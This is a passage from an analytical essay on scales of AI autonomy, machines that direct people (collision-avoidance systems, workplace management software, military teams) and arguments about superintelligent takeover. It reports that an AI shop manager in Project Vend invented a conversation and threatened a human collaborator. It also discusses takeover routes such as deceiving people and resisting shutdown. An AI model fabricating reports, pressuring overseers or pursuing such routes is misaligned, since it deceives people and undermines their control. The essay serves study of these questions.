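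The grid therefore places a machine that works entirely through people one step below a machine with its own motors and valves. The irrigation machine would score 4 if it ran the whole valley by telling farmers what to do, and 5 if it ran the valley entirely through robots. The lower score makes some sense as a measure of risk if the farmers are free to refuse, because they can catch a mistake before they carry it out. If they can't refuse, it is hard to see why a machine that has to go through them should count as safer.

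### The scales that do mention other workers

Zheng and colleagues' highest level of capability requires an agent that can run an entire operation independently. One of their example roles is "Plant Manager". A human plant manager spends much of her day directing other people, but their examples of this level are a self-running supply chain and unmanned manufacturing, and an unmanned plant has no staff to manage. The lone machine in the bearing factory might therefore well qualify.

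Chojecki is more explicit. His scale has ten axes, one of which is "Sociality/Coordination", and an agent needs at least 0.7 on it to reach AAI-4, which he glosses as the ability to orchestrate teams of agents or humans. He measures coordination by comparing how well a system does a task with one active role and with several, while keeping the tools and the total budget the same. Leaving out a tiny term that prevents division by zero, the gain on a task is

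*s* = (best team score − solo score) / (1 − solo score)

or zero if the team does no better. Suppose the system scores 0.6 alone and 0.8 as a team. It has closed half of the remaining gap, so *s* = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Chojecki averages this over the tasks and subtracts a penalty for deadlocks, loops and idle chatter. With a penalty of 20% the score falls to 0.4. He then rescales it between two reference values.

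The formula measures how much teamwork helps, and it has no term for who gives the orders. A group of identical programs that voted on every step could score as high as a group with a boss. The formula would also be an odd measure of greatness, because a machine that did every task perfectly by itself would gain nothing from a team and so would score zero on coordination. The overall index multiplies the axes together, so it would also be zero, and the machine would fail the gate for AGI. Chojecki presumably didn't intend this, but it follows from his definitions taken literally.

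His numbered gates end at AAI-4, but he also argues that a system at AAI-3, which he calls "Baby AGI", would under certain conditions improve itself until it reached AAI-5, or superintelligence. This claim is about rates of improvement and doesn't depend on anyone obeying the machine.

Shajari's scale comes closest to putting command at the top. At its highest level, an agent can act and also delegate bounded authority to subordinates, so it does direct others, at least if they obey. However, the person or organisation that authorises the agent limits its authority, and the system can reduce that authority at any time. This is what a person would want from a deputy, and the opposite of a commander that nobody can remove. In one of Shajari's examples, an agent that trades on financial markets is approved on the assumption of fairly normal conditions. When the market falls into turmoil, the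 system restricts the agent to making recommendations, although the agent itself has not changed.

The word "dominance" also appears in work on data agents, where it refers to taking the lead in a data task. *A Survey of Data Agents* describes its levels as a gradual transfer of "dominance and responsibility" from the human to the agent, with the human starting out as a "hands-on dominator". A related paper, *Data Agents* (2026), has agents "dominate the end-to-end workflow" at Level 3 while humans supervise. An agent can lead a task in this sense without dominating the human, since an analyst who asks it to chart last year's sales by region can still delete the charts if she dislikes them.

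### The case against a single ladder

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that high automation can go together with high human control, and Morris and colleagues cite him for this view. A digital camera, one of his examples, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when, and can discard the picture. Shneiderman therefore puts automation and human control on separate axes and encourages designers to aim for high levels of both.

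The photographer does seem to have given up control of the focus, which the camera automated, so a defender of the ladder could still apply it to each small function. But Shneiderman is interested in control of the photograph as a whole. His argument shows that a designer can add a great deal of automation without moving towards level 10 of the Sheridan scale, where people have no control by definition. It doesn't show that every kind of automation leaves people in control.

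A ladder also requires that any two systems be comparable, and grants of authority often aren't. Shajari defines one grant as contained in another if it is no more permissive in any respect. Suppose one trading agent may buy up to a million dollars of government bonds, and another may buy only 10,000 dollars of assets, but of any kind. Neither grant contains the other, because each permits something the other forbids. Grants of authority are therefore only partially ordered, and ranking these two agents requires a judgement about which permission matters more.

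Researchers also disagree about which properties belong on which scale. Zheng and colleagues include reversibility in their levels of permitted autonomy. At A3, either a human must approve the agent's actions, or people must be able to undo them or limit the damage. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five user roles, puts reversibility on a separate scale of "agency", because whether we can undo an action depends on the action and not on who approved it. Deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible even if a manager approved it. I find the separate scales clearer, although a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised has to consider both autonomy and reversibility.

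Researchers had used levels of automation to predict that more automation improves routine work and lowers workload, but that people cope worse when it fails because they have lost track of what it was doing. Much of the support came from laboratory experiments with fairly simple tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, looked for this trade-off among professional operators in a realistic plant simulator and did not find it. Their result weakens the case for choosing a level from a table and expecting a known effect on operators. It doesn't refute the laboratory results, since trained crews may have ways of keeping track that students lack.

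### Why designers and regulators keep using levels

Without a scale of autonomy, a regulator might apply the same rules to a program that follows a fixed script and to one that makes its own plans. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that this would create needless barriers for some agents and dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. Eliot wants a shared scale to help law firms compare the claims of software vendors who exaggerate.

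Zheng and colleagues show how a company can use levels while separating what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. Reviewers first assess the agent's abilities, which set an upper limit on the autonomy they may allow. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they move to a lower one. If the risk is still too high at A1, where the agent acts only when a person calls it, the developers must redesign the application. Using this process, ExxonMobil assessed a data engineering agent as highly capable but deliberately held it to a lower level. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

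Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find that level, evaluators set a target success rate and test the agent alone, then add human help until it reaches the target. Suppose the target is 90%, and the agent succeeds 70% of the time alone, 85% with human approvals, and 93% with both approvals and advice. It gets Level 3, because it needed a human consultant's advice to reach the target. If the target were 80%, the same agent would get Level 4, because approvals would be enough.

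The test is concrete, but it fits awkwardly with their view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. An agent that gets better at the task will need less help and move up a level, even if its designers haven't changed when it stops to ask. They also concede that a lower level may not be much safer. An agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks "approve" poses a similar risk to one that needs no click.

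These are good reasons to have levels for a particular purpose, such as deciding how closely to supervise a piece of software, but they don't justify treating the top of one scale as the point all machines are heading for. A buyer of legal software can use Levels 1 to 4 without believing in Level 6.

### The top level as a line not to cross

Some scales end at a level that their creators think nobody should build. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank agents by how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model only processes text. Higher up, it chooses which tools to use and whether to continue, and at the top it can write and run new code beyond limits that people set in advance. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, so developers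 should stop short of the top level and keep some human control.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are slightly more permissive. They consider full autonomy undesirable because the person in charge loses control, but make an exception for a system that is contained, reliably aligned with human aims and very limited in what it can do. Feng and colleagues also see some justification for Level 5 agents in closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

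How much such a prohibition would cover depends on the scale it uses. Lassiter and Bent report that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is plausible if "full" means doing every task without oversight, as it does for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. But the OECD's top level only requires a system to act entirely on its own, so an old irrigation timer could qualify. Aguirre avoids some of this problem because he worries most about systems that are high in autonomy, generality and intelligence together, and he would regulate systems with only one or two of those properties more lightly. By that standard, neither the timer nor the chess engine Stockfish would be a major concern.

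A rule against full autonomy could miss a machine that commands people. Suppose a machine directs 10,000 workers who have nowhere else to go, and a supervisor must approve each of its orders. She approves them all, because she can't check them and the machine has usually been right. On most of these scales the machine is not fully autonomous, because a human approves everything it does.

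## How does commanding others differ from working without supervision?

A machine works without supervision if nobody directs it or checks what it does, and it commands if it directs others. The lone machine in the bearing factory is unsupervised but commands nobody, while the machine with 10,000 trapped workers is constantly supervised as it commands them all. Most machines that direct people today do so because an organisation has given them authority over one narrow matter, which it can take back.

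In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2015) attributed part of the confusion about autonomy to three meanings of the word: how far a human controls the machine, how complex the machine is, and what kind of decision it makes. These vary independently. A toaster and a land mine both rely on simple mechanical switches and work without human intervention once they are on, but the mine is far more dangerous. A thermostat works unsupervised in an empty house, although it can do only a few things.

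Scharre's "command-and-control relationship" runs from the person to the machine. If we also ask about orders that go the other way, we get four questions for any machine:

1. How capable is it?
2. Who can overrule it?
3. Whom does it direct?
4. Can they refuse or leave?

The table lists the answers to these questions for eight machines. TCAS is a collision avoidance system for aircraft, an orchestrator is an AI agent that assigns work to other agents, and a "minotaur" is a military team in which a machine directs soldiers.

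| Machine | How capable is it? | Who can overrule it? | Whom does it direct? | Can they refuse or leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Compares a temperature with a setting | Anyone who can reach the dial | Nobody | Nobody to ask |
| Driverless car | Drives, and does little else | The passenger chooses the destination, and the operator can withdraw the car | Nobody | Nobody to ask |
| Highly capable question-answering system | May know more than most experts | The user can ignore it, and its owner can withdraw it | Nobody, unless people treat its answers as instructions | Yes |
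| TCAS | Tracks nearby aircraft and chooses up or down | Pilots in a few emergencies, and the states that make the rules | Pilots, usually for less than a minute | Only if obeying would endanger the aircraft |
| Management software | Assigns, times and rates work | The employer | Workers | They can quit if they can afford to |
| Orchestrator | Plans a job and divides it up | Its user or developer | Other software agents | They seldom have any aim that would make them refuse |
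| AI shop manager | Runs much of a small business, with mistakes | The company that installed it | Employees and contractors | Yes |
| Minotaur | Chooses targets and sets priorities | Human officers higher up | Soldiers | Hardly, since armies punish disobedience and desertion |

A question-answering system could know more than any human expert and still, like the thermostat, direct no one. If a patient follows its advice about her pills, it has some power over her in Dahl's sense, but she is free to ignore it and ask a pharmacist. TCAS can do very little, but pilots must follow its instructions even when a human air traffic controller tells them to do something else.

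### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It works independently of ground equipment. When another aircraft comes close, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, a voice calling "traffic, traffic". If a collision threatens, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". TCAS doesn't plan routes or manage traffic, and its resolution advisories only move an aircraft up or down.

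On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 airliner were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the events almost second by second in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). At 21:34:42 both crews heard "traffic, traffic" from their onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS). Seven seconds later the controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict too late, told the Tupolev to descend quickly. Its crew was just starting down when, at 21:34:56, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

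A copilot seated behind the Tupolev's commander, with no assigned role on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back on the column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. When the controller repeated his instruction, the pilot pushed the column forward again. The Boeing's pilot, meanwhile, followed his own TCAS instruction to descend. Both aircraft were still descending when they collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

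The human controller in Zurich, whom the Tupolev's crew trusted, had poor information about the situation. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled his visual collision alert and the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was on their left.

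But the BFU also blamed the rules, which it found incomplete and partly contradictory. The description of TCAS in the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, though the airline's regulations also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, had already told pilots in its 1997 training objectives to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller's instructions. ICAO (2002) reminded its member states of this in a letter after the collision.

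In a similar accident over Japan in January 2001, two large jets nearly collided and people on board were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) reports that in both accidents, controllers gave instructions that conflicted with a TCAS advisory, and crews flew in the opposite direction to the one advised.

ICAO amended its procedures in 2003. Its wording requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may depart from the advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority. ICAO's letter cites a matching rule for controllers. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot returns to the earlier clearance.

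ICAO's reasons for putting TCAS first don't depend on the machine being more intelligent than a controller. A controller may not know about an advisory and so may contradict it by accident. The two advisories also work only as a pair, sending one aircraft up and the other down. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the other crew followed a controller who happened to pick the same direction. If the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and flown level, the controller's instruction might also have separated the aircraft. A more intelligent controller would have faced the same problem unless he knew what TCAS had just told the Boeing's crew.

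So people can have good reason to obey a machine that is much less intelligent than they are, as long as everyone else obeys it too. But the machine cannot itself force them to. In its 2015 review, EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, analysed 90 cases from en-route flight in which aircraft had come closer together than the rules allow. In two of the seven most severe cases, a crew had failed to follow a TCAS advisory.

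### Software that manages workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job, such as assigning shifts or rating performance. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) describes its use in Amazon's warehouses, where handheld devices tell workers what to collect and where to find it. The software chooses storage locations to cut collection time, instead of giving each product a fixed shelf, so workers couldn't find the products without it. In long-haul trucking, logistics software assigns loads and routes, while sensors report a driver's speed and performance. Some systems penalise drivers automatically.

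The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States to find out how common such software is (*Algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). Mid-level managers reported which of 15 tools their firms used. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a later OECD brief on the survey, lists four tools that instruct workers, for example by allocating schedules. Seven others monitor things such as working time, location and the tone of calls, and four evaluate workers by setting targets, ranking them, or rewarding or sanctioning their performance.

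In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used at least one of these tools, compared with between 76% and 81% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76% of American managers worked in firms that used ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often used between three and five.

The OECD counts a firm as an adopter if it uses a single tool, even one that only records working hours, and it includes tools that collect data without processing it. Its figures therefore don't show that software manages nine out of ten American workers. The European Parliament study *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (EPRS, 2025) cites other surveys with much lower figures, 42.3% of workers and 14.5% of firms. It also finds that most tools assist managers rather than decide alone.

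Tools that could seriously harm a worker are less common. Across the six countries, 14% of managers reported software that penalizes poor performance, and 23% reported software that rewards good performance. None of the 15 tools fires workers, so the survey doesn't measure how often software does so.

The survey also suggests that management software shifts autonomy from workers to managers. Managers who used the tools often said they made better decisions, partly because they had more autonomy. FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024) surveyed more than 6,000 union members in four Nordic countries. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced some form of algorithmic management, and these workers reported less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress. The two surveys covered different countries, and union members may not be typical workers, so we can't combine the results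 into one measurement. But the same program could plausibly give managers more autonomy by letting them set targets, while leaving the workers who have to meet those targets with less.

Managers can also find it harder to overrule the software than their formal authority would suggest. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, mentioned by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. A manager who doesn't understand a rating may leave it unchanged despite having the right to change it.

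The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers some of this for people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so.

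The directive therefore still allows software to give a courier orders all day, as long as it doesn't end her job by itself. It leaves most of the machine's command in place and strengthens the human's ability to overrule it. It doesn't cover ordinary warehouse employees, though the OECD reports that Europe is actively debating wider rules on algorithmic management.

Even without legal protection, a worker can usually quit. But if most firms in her trade use similar management software, her next manager will probably be automated too. No single machine dominates her in that case, because each program belongs to a different employer who can replace it, though her situation might feel much the same from one job to the next.

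### Agents that direct other agents or hire people

Suppose a publisher asks an orchestrator for a report on house prices in five cities. The orchestrator splits the request by city and starts a sub-agent for each. It gives each sub-agent a goal, a set of tools, a limit on time or spending, and a format for the answer. When the results come back, it checks them against the original request. It might find that one sub-agent used rents instead of prices, and send the work back with a correction or give the job to a new sub-agent. Finally, it combines the five answers.

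An orchestrator can check its sub-agents' work best when there is an objective test. If the sub-agents write software, the orchestrator can run the program and see whether it works. If they write market reports, it may have to rely on its own judgement or ask another agent to review them, and the two agents might miss the same mistake.

An orchestrator directs its sub-agents, but if they have no goals of their own, this is little more than power over a light switch. Feng and colleagues add that a medical agent doesn't become a chatbot's user just by asking it to clarify a patient's question, because the chatbot made the original request. This is a sensible way to tell who directs whom in a chain of software, but it doesn't show whether the directed agent could have refused. An orchestrator would exercise much more power if it got another company's purchasing agent to accept a worse price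 than the agent would otherwise have accepted.

AI managers that direct people have to deal with agents that have their own goals. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run cafés and shops, tested this on a small scale in Project Vend. They let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Claude chose products, set prices and asked people from Andon Labs to restock the shelves. It also made up a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to look for another restocking service.

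A human manager may have considerable power over a supplier he threatens to replace. The machine made the same threat to one of the companies running the experiment, which could have ended the experiment. In Dahl's terms, the machine had a means of power but almost no base. The managers at Andon Labs's other businesses have a better base, since people there depend on the jobs for wages, but Andon Labs pays those wages.

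### Machines that direct soldiers

Scharre has argued that future armies will do best with "centaur" teams, in which people supply judgement and flexibility while machines supply speed and strength. The name comes from the mythical creature with a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke think many teams will look more like minotaurs, with a machine as the head and people as the body.

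They think AI is already better at the thinking involved in war than robots are at the physical work. A computer can combine drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals to pick out enemy tanks faster than people can. But robots struggle in mud, forests and ruined buildings, and people still have to haul ammunition, build defences and clear houses. If machines can replace officers sooner than infantrymen, an army that automates whatever it can will end up with machines directing people.

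Two pressures would push armies further in this direction. As battles get faster, people have less time to decide, so an army that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't. Soldiers also tend to trust a system that has usually been right, which researchers call automation bias. An AI battlefield assistant might begin by giving advice, but a soldier who ignores good advice puts her squad at risk. Sparrow and Henschke expect that soldiers will come to feel bound to follow the advice, and that military rules may later require them to.

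Scharre's main reason for keeping people in charge is that AI copes badly with unexpected situations and moral dilemmas. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes the decision simpler. In some battles, for example, every enemy submarine in an area may be a legitimate target, so the machine only has to recognise submarines. This reply is fairly convincing for submarines but much less so for a street where soldiers and civilians mix. Civilians live in many of the places where an army would most need human bodies, so the conditions that favour a minotaur, simple decisions and a need for human bodies, may not occur together as often as they must for the argument to hold.

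Some of Sparrow and Henschke's examples also concern loss of oversight more than command. The US military has an automated gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, but a human must authorise its targets. Scharre calls this a centaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is really a minotaur, because the human is unlikely to contradict the machine. If they are right, the gun is more autonomous in practice than the authorisation requirement suggests, but it still directs the human to do little except give permission. They also suggest treating the people who load and repair autonomous weapons as the minotaur's body, but by that reasoning a car would command its mechanic. A headset that sends a squad into a particular building is a much clearer case of command.

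Sparrow and Henschke accept that the label depends on where we draw the boundary of the team. An AI squad leader would presumably answer to human officers, and an AI general to the civilian government, so a team that looks like a minotaur from inside the squad may look like a centaur from headquarters. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that machines would be running the war, but it is less reassuring to a private under fire, who can't appeal to the humans above the machine before obeying it.

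### Refusing an order and giving one

A machine can also gain influence by refusing people's orders. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that some machines should be able to refuse, and uses the guide dog as her model. If a blind handler tells her dog to cross the road when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is, because its trainers taught it to put her safety first.

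Mirsky describes how a guide robot could make a similar decision. The robot has a standing goal of keeping its handler safe, and it has her latest instruction. It works out what she is trying to do and checks whether her plan conflicts with either. If it does, the robot can ask her what she means, suggest something else or, if necessary, override her. For example, if she asks for a left turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing she can't use safely, the robot could propose another route to her destination before they set off.

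A refusal usually leaves the other person much freer than an order does. If a dog's handler has five options at a crossroads, including staying put, the dog's refusal to go north leaves her with four. An order to go east that she must obey leaves her with one. With *n* options, a single refusal leaves *n* − 1 and a binding order leaves 1.

But enough refusals can have the same effect as an order. A dog that refused every direction except east would have chosen the route without giving an order. The machine in the irrigation valley could likewise choose the crop by refusing to release water for anything except barley. The farmers would still be formally free to plant almonds, but they would all grow barley. We therefore have to look at what a machine can veto, as well as what it tells people to do.

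Some of Mirsky's other examples are closer to command. A guide dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle briefly takes control of both their paths. In another example, a surgical robot stops a human surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding. She notes that a machine that refuses commands for good reason can seem to have higher status and more power than one that always complies.

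Mirsky also points out that the machine disobeys its user, not its developers. The dog that ignores its handler is doing what its trainers wanted, and she thinks human designers should keep ultimate control. This kind of intelligent disobedience moves authority from the machine's user to its designers. A machine that refused to let its designers change it or switch it off would be different, because it would be harder to remove.

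ICAO's rule allows pilots some intelligent disobedience. When TCAS gives an order, a pilot may refuse it if obeying would endanger the aircraft. The exception is narrow because a crew that refuses for a bad reason also endangers the people in the other aircraft, who are relying on that crew to comply.

### Is lent command a stage on the way to dominance?

None of these machines meets all three conditions for dominance. The thermostat and the driverless car direct nobody, and the question-answering system directs people only when they treat its answers as instructions. Management software, orchestrators and AI shop managers do direct others, but the people among them can usually quit. Pilots can hardly refuse TCAS, but it directs them for only about half a minute at a time. A minotaur could keep soldiers under its command for a whole war, because a soldier who disobeys or deserts may go to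 prison. But the people who installed these machines can replace them.

A machine with more command is not necessarily closer to dominance, because it may still be easy to remove. If ICAO let TCAS choose every aircraft's route and speed from take-off to landing, while controllers kept their training and equipment, the system would command far more than it does today, but states could still go back to human controllers by changing the rule. Amazon's software, by contrast, could become much harder to remove while giving exactly the same instructions, if after ten years of algorithmic storage nobody could run the warehouse without it.

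Lent command therefore differs from dominance, and a machine doesn't move from one to the other just by giving more orders. While its command is lent, the machine's power mostly belongs to someone else, as it did with the computer that took over the foreman's scheduling. Pilots follow TCAS because states require them to, and a soldier would follow an AI squad leader because the army would punish her if she didn't. If the state or army withdrew its support, pilots and soldiers would be free to ignore the machine's orders.

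The ladder view is still partly right, because a machine with lent authority already has people who are used to obeying it, and it may control the information they need to do their jobs. If its owners later lost the ability to replace it, perhaps because they had come to depend on it, the machine wouldn't need to win anyone's obedience from scratch. A warehouse worker might notice no change, since her handheld device would show the same instructions as before.

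## Would superior intelligence give a machine power over everyone else?

A superintelligent machine would have power over everyone else only if it could act on the world through computers, money or people, and if nobody could catch up with it or shut it down in time. Nick Bostrom and others think a superintelligence could meet both conditions. Their critics doubt that machines can improve themselves quickly enough for that, or that a machine could achieve much without laboratories, factories and people's cooperation. The dispute is about a machine's abilities rather than its goals.

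### Turing, Good and the intelligence explosion

The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of the argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He suggested that once machines had started to think, they would soon outstrip people. They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as Butler had imagined in *Erewhon*.

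A machine with superior intelligence would not necessarily have power over everyone else. During the war Turing worked at Bletchley Park, where some of the cleverest people in Britain broke German codes. In 1941 he and three colleagues had to write to Churchill because they couldn't get enough clerks. Churchill made sure they got the staff, but nobody at Bletchley could have given him orders.

Irving John Good, a statistician who worked with Turing at Bletchley, explained how machines might become far more intelligent than people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. It could lead to utopia or to human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) presents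 this as a short argument. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

The argument works fairly well for one generation of machines. If people build a machine that designs machines better than they do, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. But the improvement may be small, and the next one may take as long or longer, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

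### Bostrom's route to a singleton

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained in more detail how intelligence could lead to power. In his scenario, a machine roughly as capable as its human designers starts improving itself and before long far exceeds them. It then has, or can soon acquire, six skills that he calls superpowers: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. These give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. If the machine uses that advantage, it becomes a singleton, the single highest authority in the world.

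Bostrom describes the speed of the self-improvement with a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further point of intelligence takes. If a team supplies 100 units of effort a month and each point takes 20, the system gains 5 points a month.

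An explosion becomes possible once the system does most of the design work. Let *I* be its intelligence, and suppose its effort is proportional to *I*. What happens next depends on how recalcitrance changes as *I* rises:

| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement is proportional to | Each doubling of *I* takes |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | *I*² | Half as long as the one before |
| Stays the same | *I* | The same time |
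| Rises as *I* | A constant | Twice as long as the one before |
| Rises as *I*² | 1/*I* | Four times as long as the one before |

A machine that improves itself may do so explosively, steadily or ever more slowly. Bostrom thought recalcitrance, or how hard a system is to improve, might be low around the human level, partly because a machine that could read well could take in whole libraries and partly because it could spread to existing computers. That's plausible, but there is no agreed unit of general intelligence, and nobody has measured recalcitrance over the range that matters.

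The skills are supposed to make up for the machine's lack of hands. It could hack into computers to get more processing power, earn money to rent a laboratory, and persuade a technician to run experiments. Each skill also helps with the others, since money buys access and research produces things to sell. Bostrom thinks a machine that was very good at improving its own intelligence could acquire any of the other skills it lacked.

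### What a six-month lead is worth

A decisive strategic advantage also requires that nobody else be close behind. Suppose two projects follow the same path, and the leader is ahead by a time *L*. If capability doubles every *D*, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

A six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.4 if the doubling time is a year, and by a factor of 64 if it is one month. A lead that hardly matters in ordinary conditions could therefore become enormous during an intelligence explosion.

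This calculation is only an illustration, because it treats capability as a single quantity that can double, keeps the doubling time fixed, and assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If a spy or a departing employee cut the lead from six months to two, the factor would fall from 64 to 4.

We also can't tell from the formula how large a factor is enough. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. That was a huge lead in one technology, but the Americans had few bombs at first and would still have needed armies to hold whatever they conquered. A defender of Bostrom can answer that a superintelligence would lead in nearly every technology, including ones that could replace the armies. That answer holds only if the machine could turn its designs into working equipment before its rivals caught up.

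### Small forces that conquered empires

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, even though nobody can say exactly how. They compare the conflict to a chess game against a much stronger program. We can confidently predict that the program will win, even though we would have to play as well as it does to predict its moves.

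The chess comparison is fairer about the choice of moves than about the starting position. Chess players start with the same pieces, and even the best program will usually lose to a grandmaster who starts with an extra queen and rook. People would start with power stations, factories, armies and the ability to switch the machine off. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a machine would avoid an open fight until it had gained control of some of these resources, perhaps by paying or deceiving people. The question is then how much it could take over before anyone noticed.

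A few groups in history have gained power over others from a weak starting position. Daniel Kokotajlo discusses three examples in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the 1510s, where new diseases didn't help the Portuguese. Kokotajlo concludes that modest advantages in technology and experience can be enough to conquer a much larger society.

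Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs did most of the fighting for Cortés, and without them his 500 soldiers would probably have died in Mexico. Similarly, a machine could offer to help one government or company against another, so it wouldn't have to defeat a united humanity.

But these are the expeditions that worked. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. The successes show that a small force can take over an empire, but not how often that happens. The conquistadors had steel, horses, ships and smallpox, but they weren't noticeably more intelligent than the people they defeated. A critic can use the same cases to argue that equipment, allies and luck decide conquests. Kokotajlo's side can reply that if a few horses made that much difference, a large gap in intelligence should make more.

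### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the first stage of Bostrom's route, the intelligence explosion. It needs growth that keeps accelerating for a long time, and he thinks the usual arguments give too little reason to expect that. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One slow step can hold up a whole process. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

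There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms. But it also explains that progress can still accelerate if more researchers work in parallel and share their results, as long as this outweighs the extra effort that each improvement takes. A lab that can run thousands of AI researchers might meet that condition.

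Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another, and multiplying the elasticities around a loop shows whether the loop can keep itself going. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in research output makes the next AI 0.8% better. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a 1% improvement leads to another 0.4%, then 0.16%, and the total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67%. If the product were above 1, each improvement would be larger than the one before.

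In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, they put existing data into the model and find that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. They also separate narrow from broad ability, because AI could get much better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. This distinction matters for Bostrom's second stage, because an explosion in machine-learning skill wouldn't help a machine rule anyone if the machine stayed bad at dealing with people.

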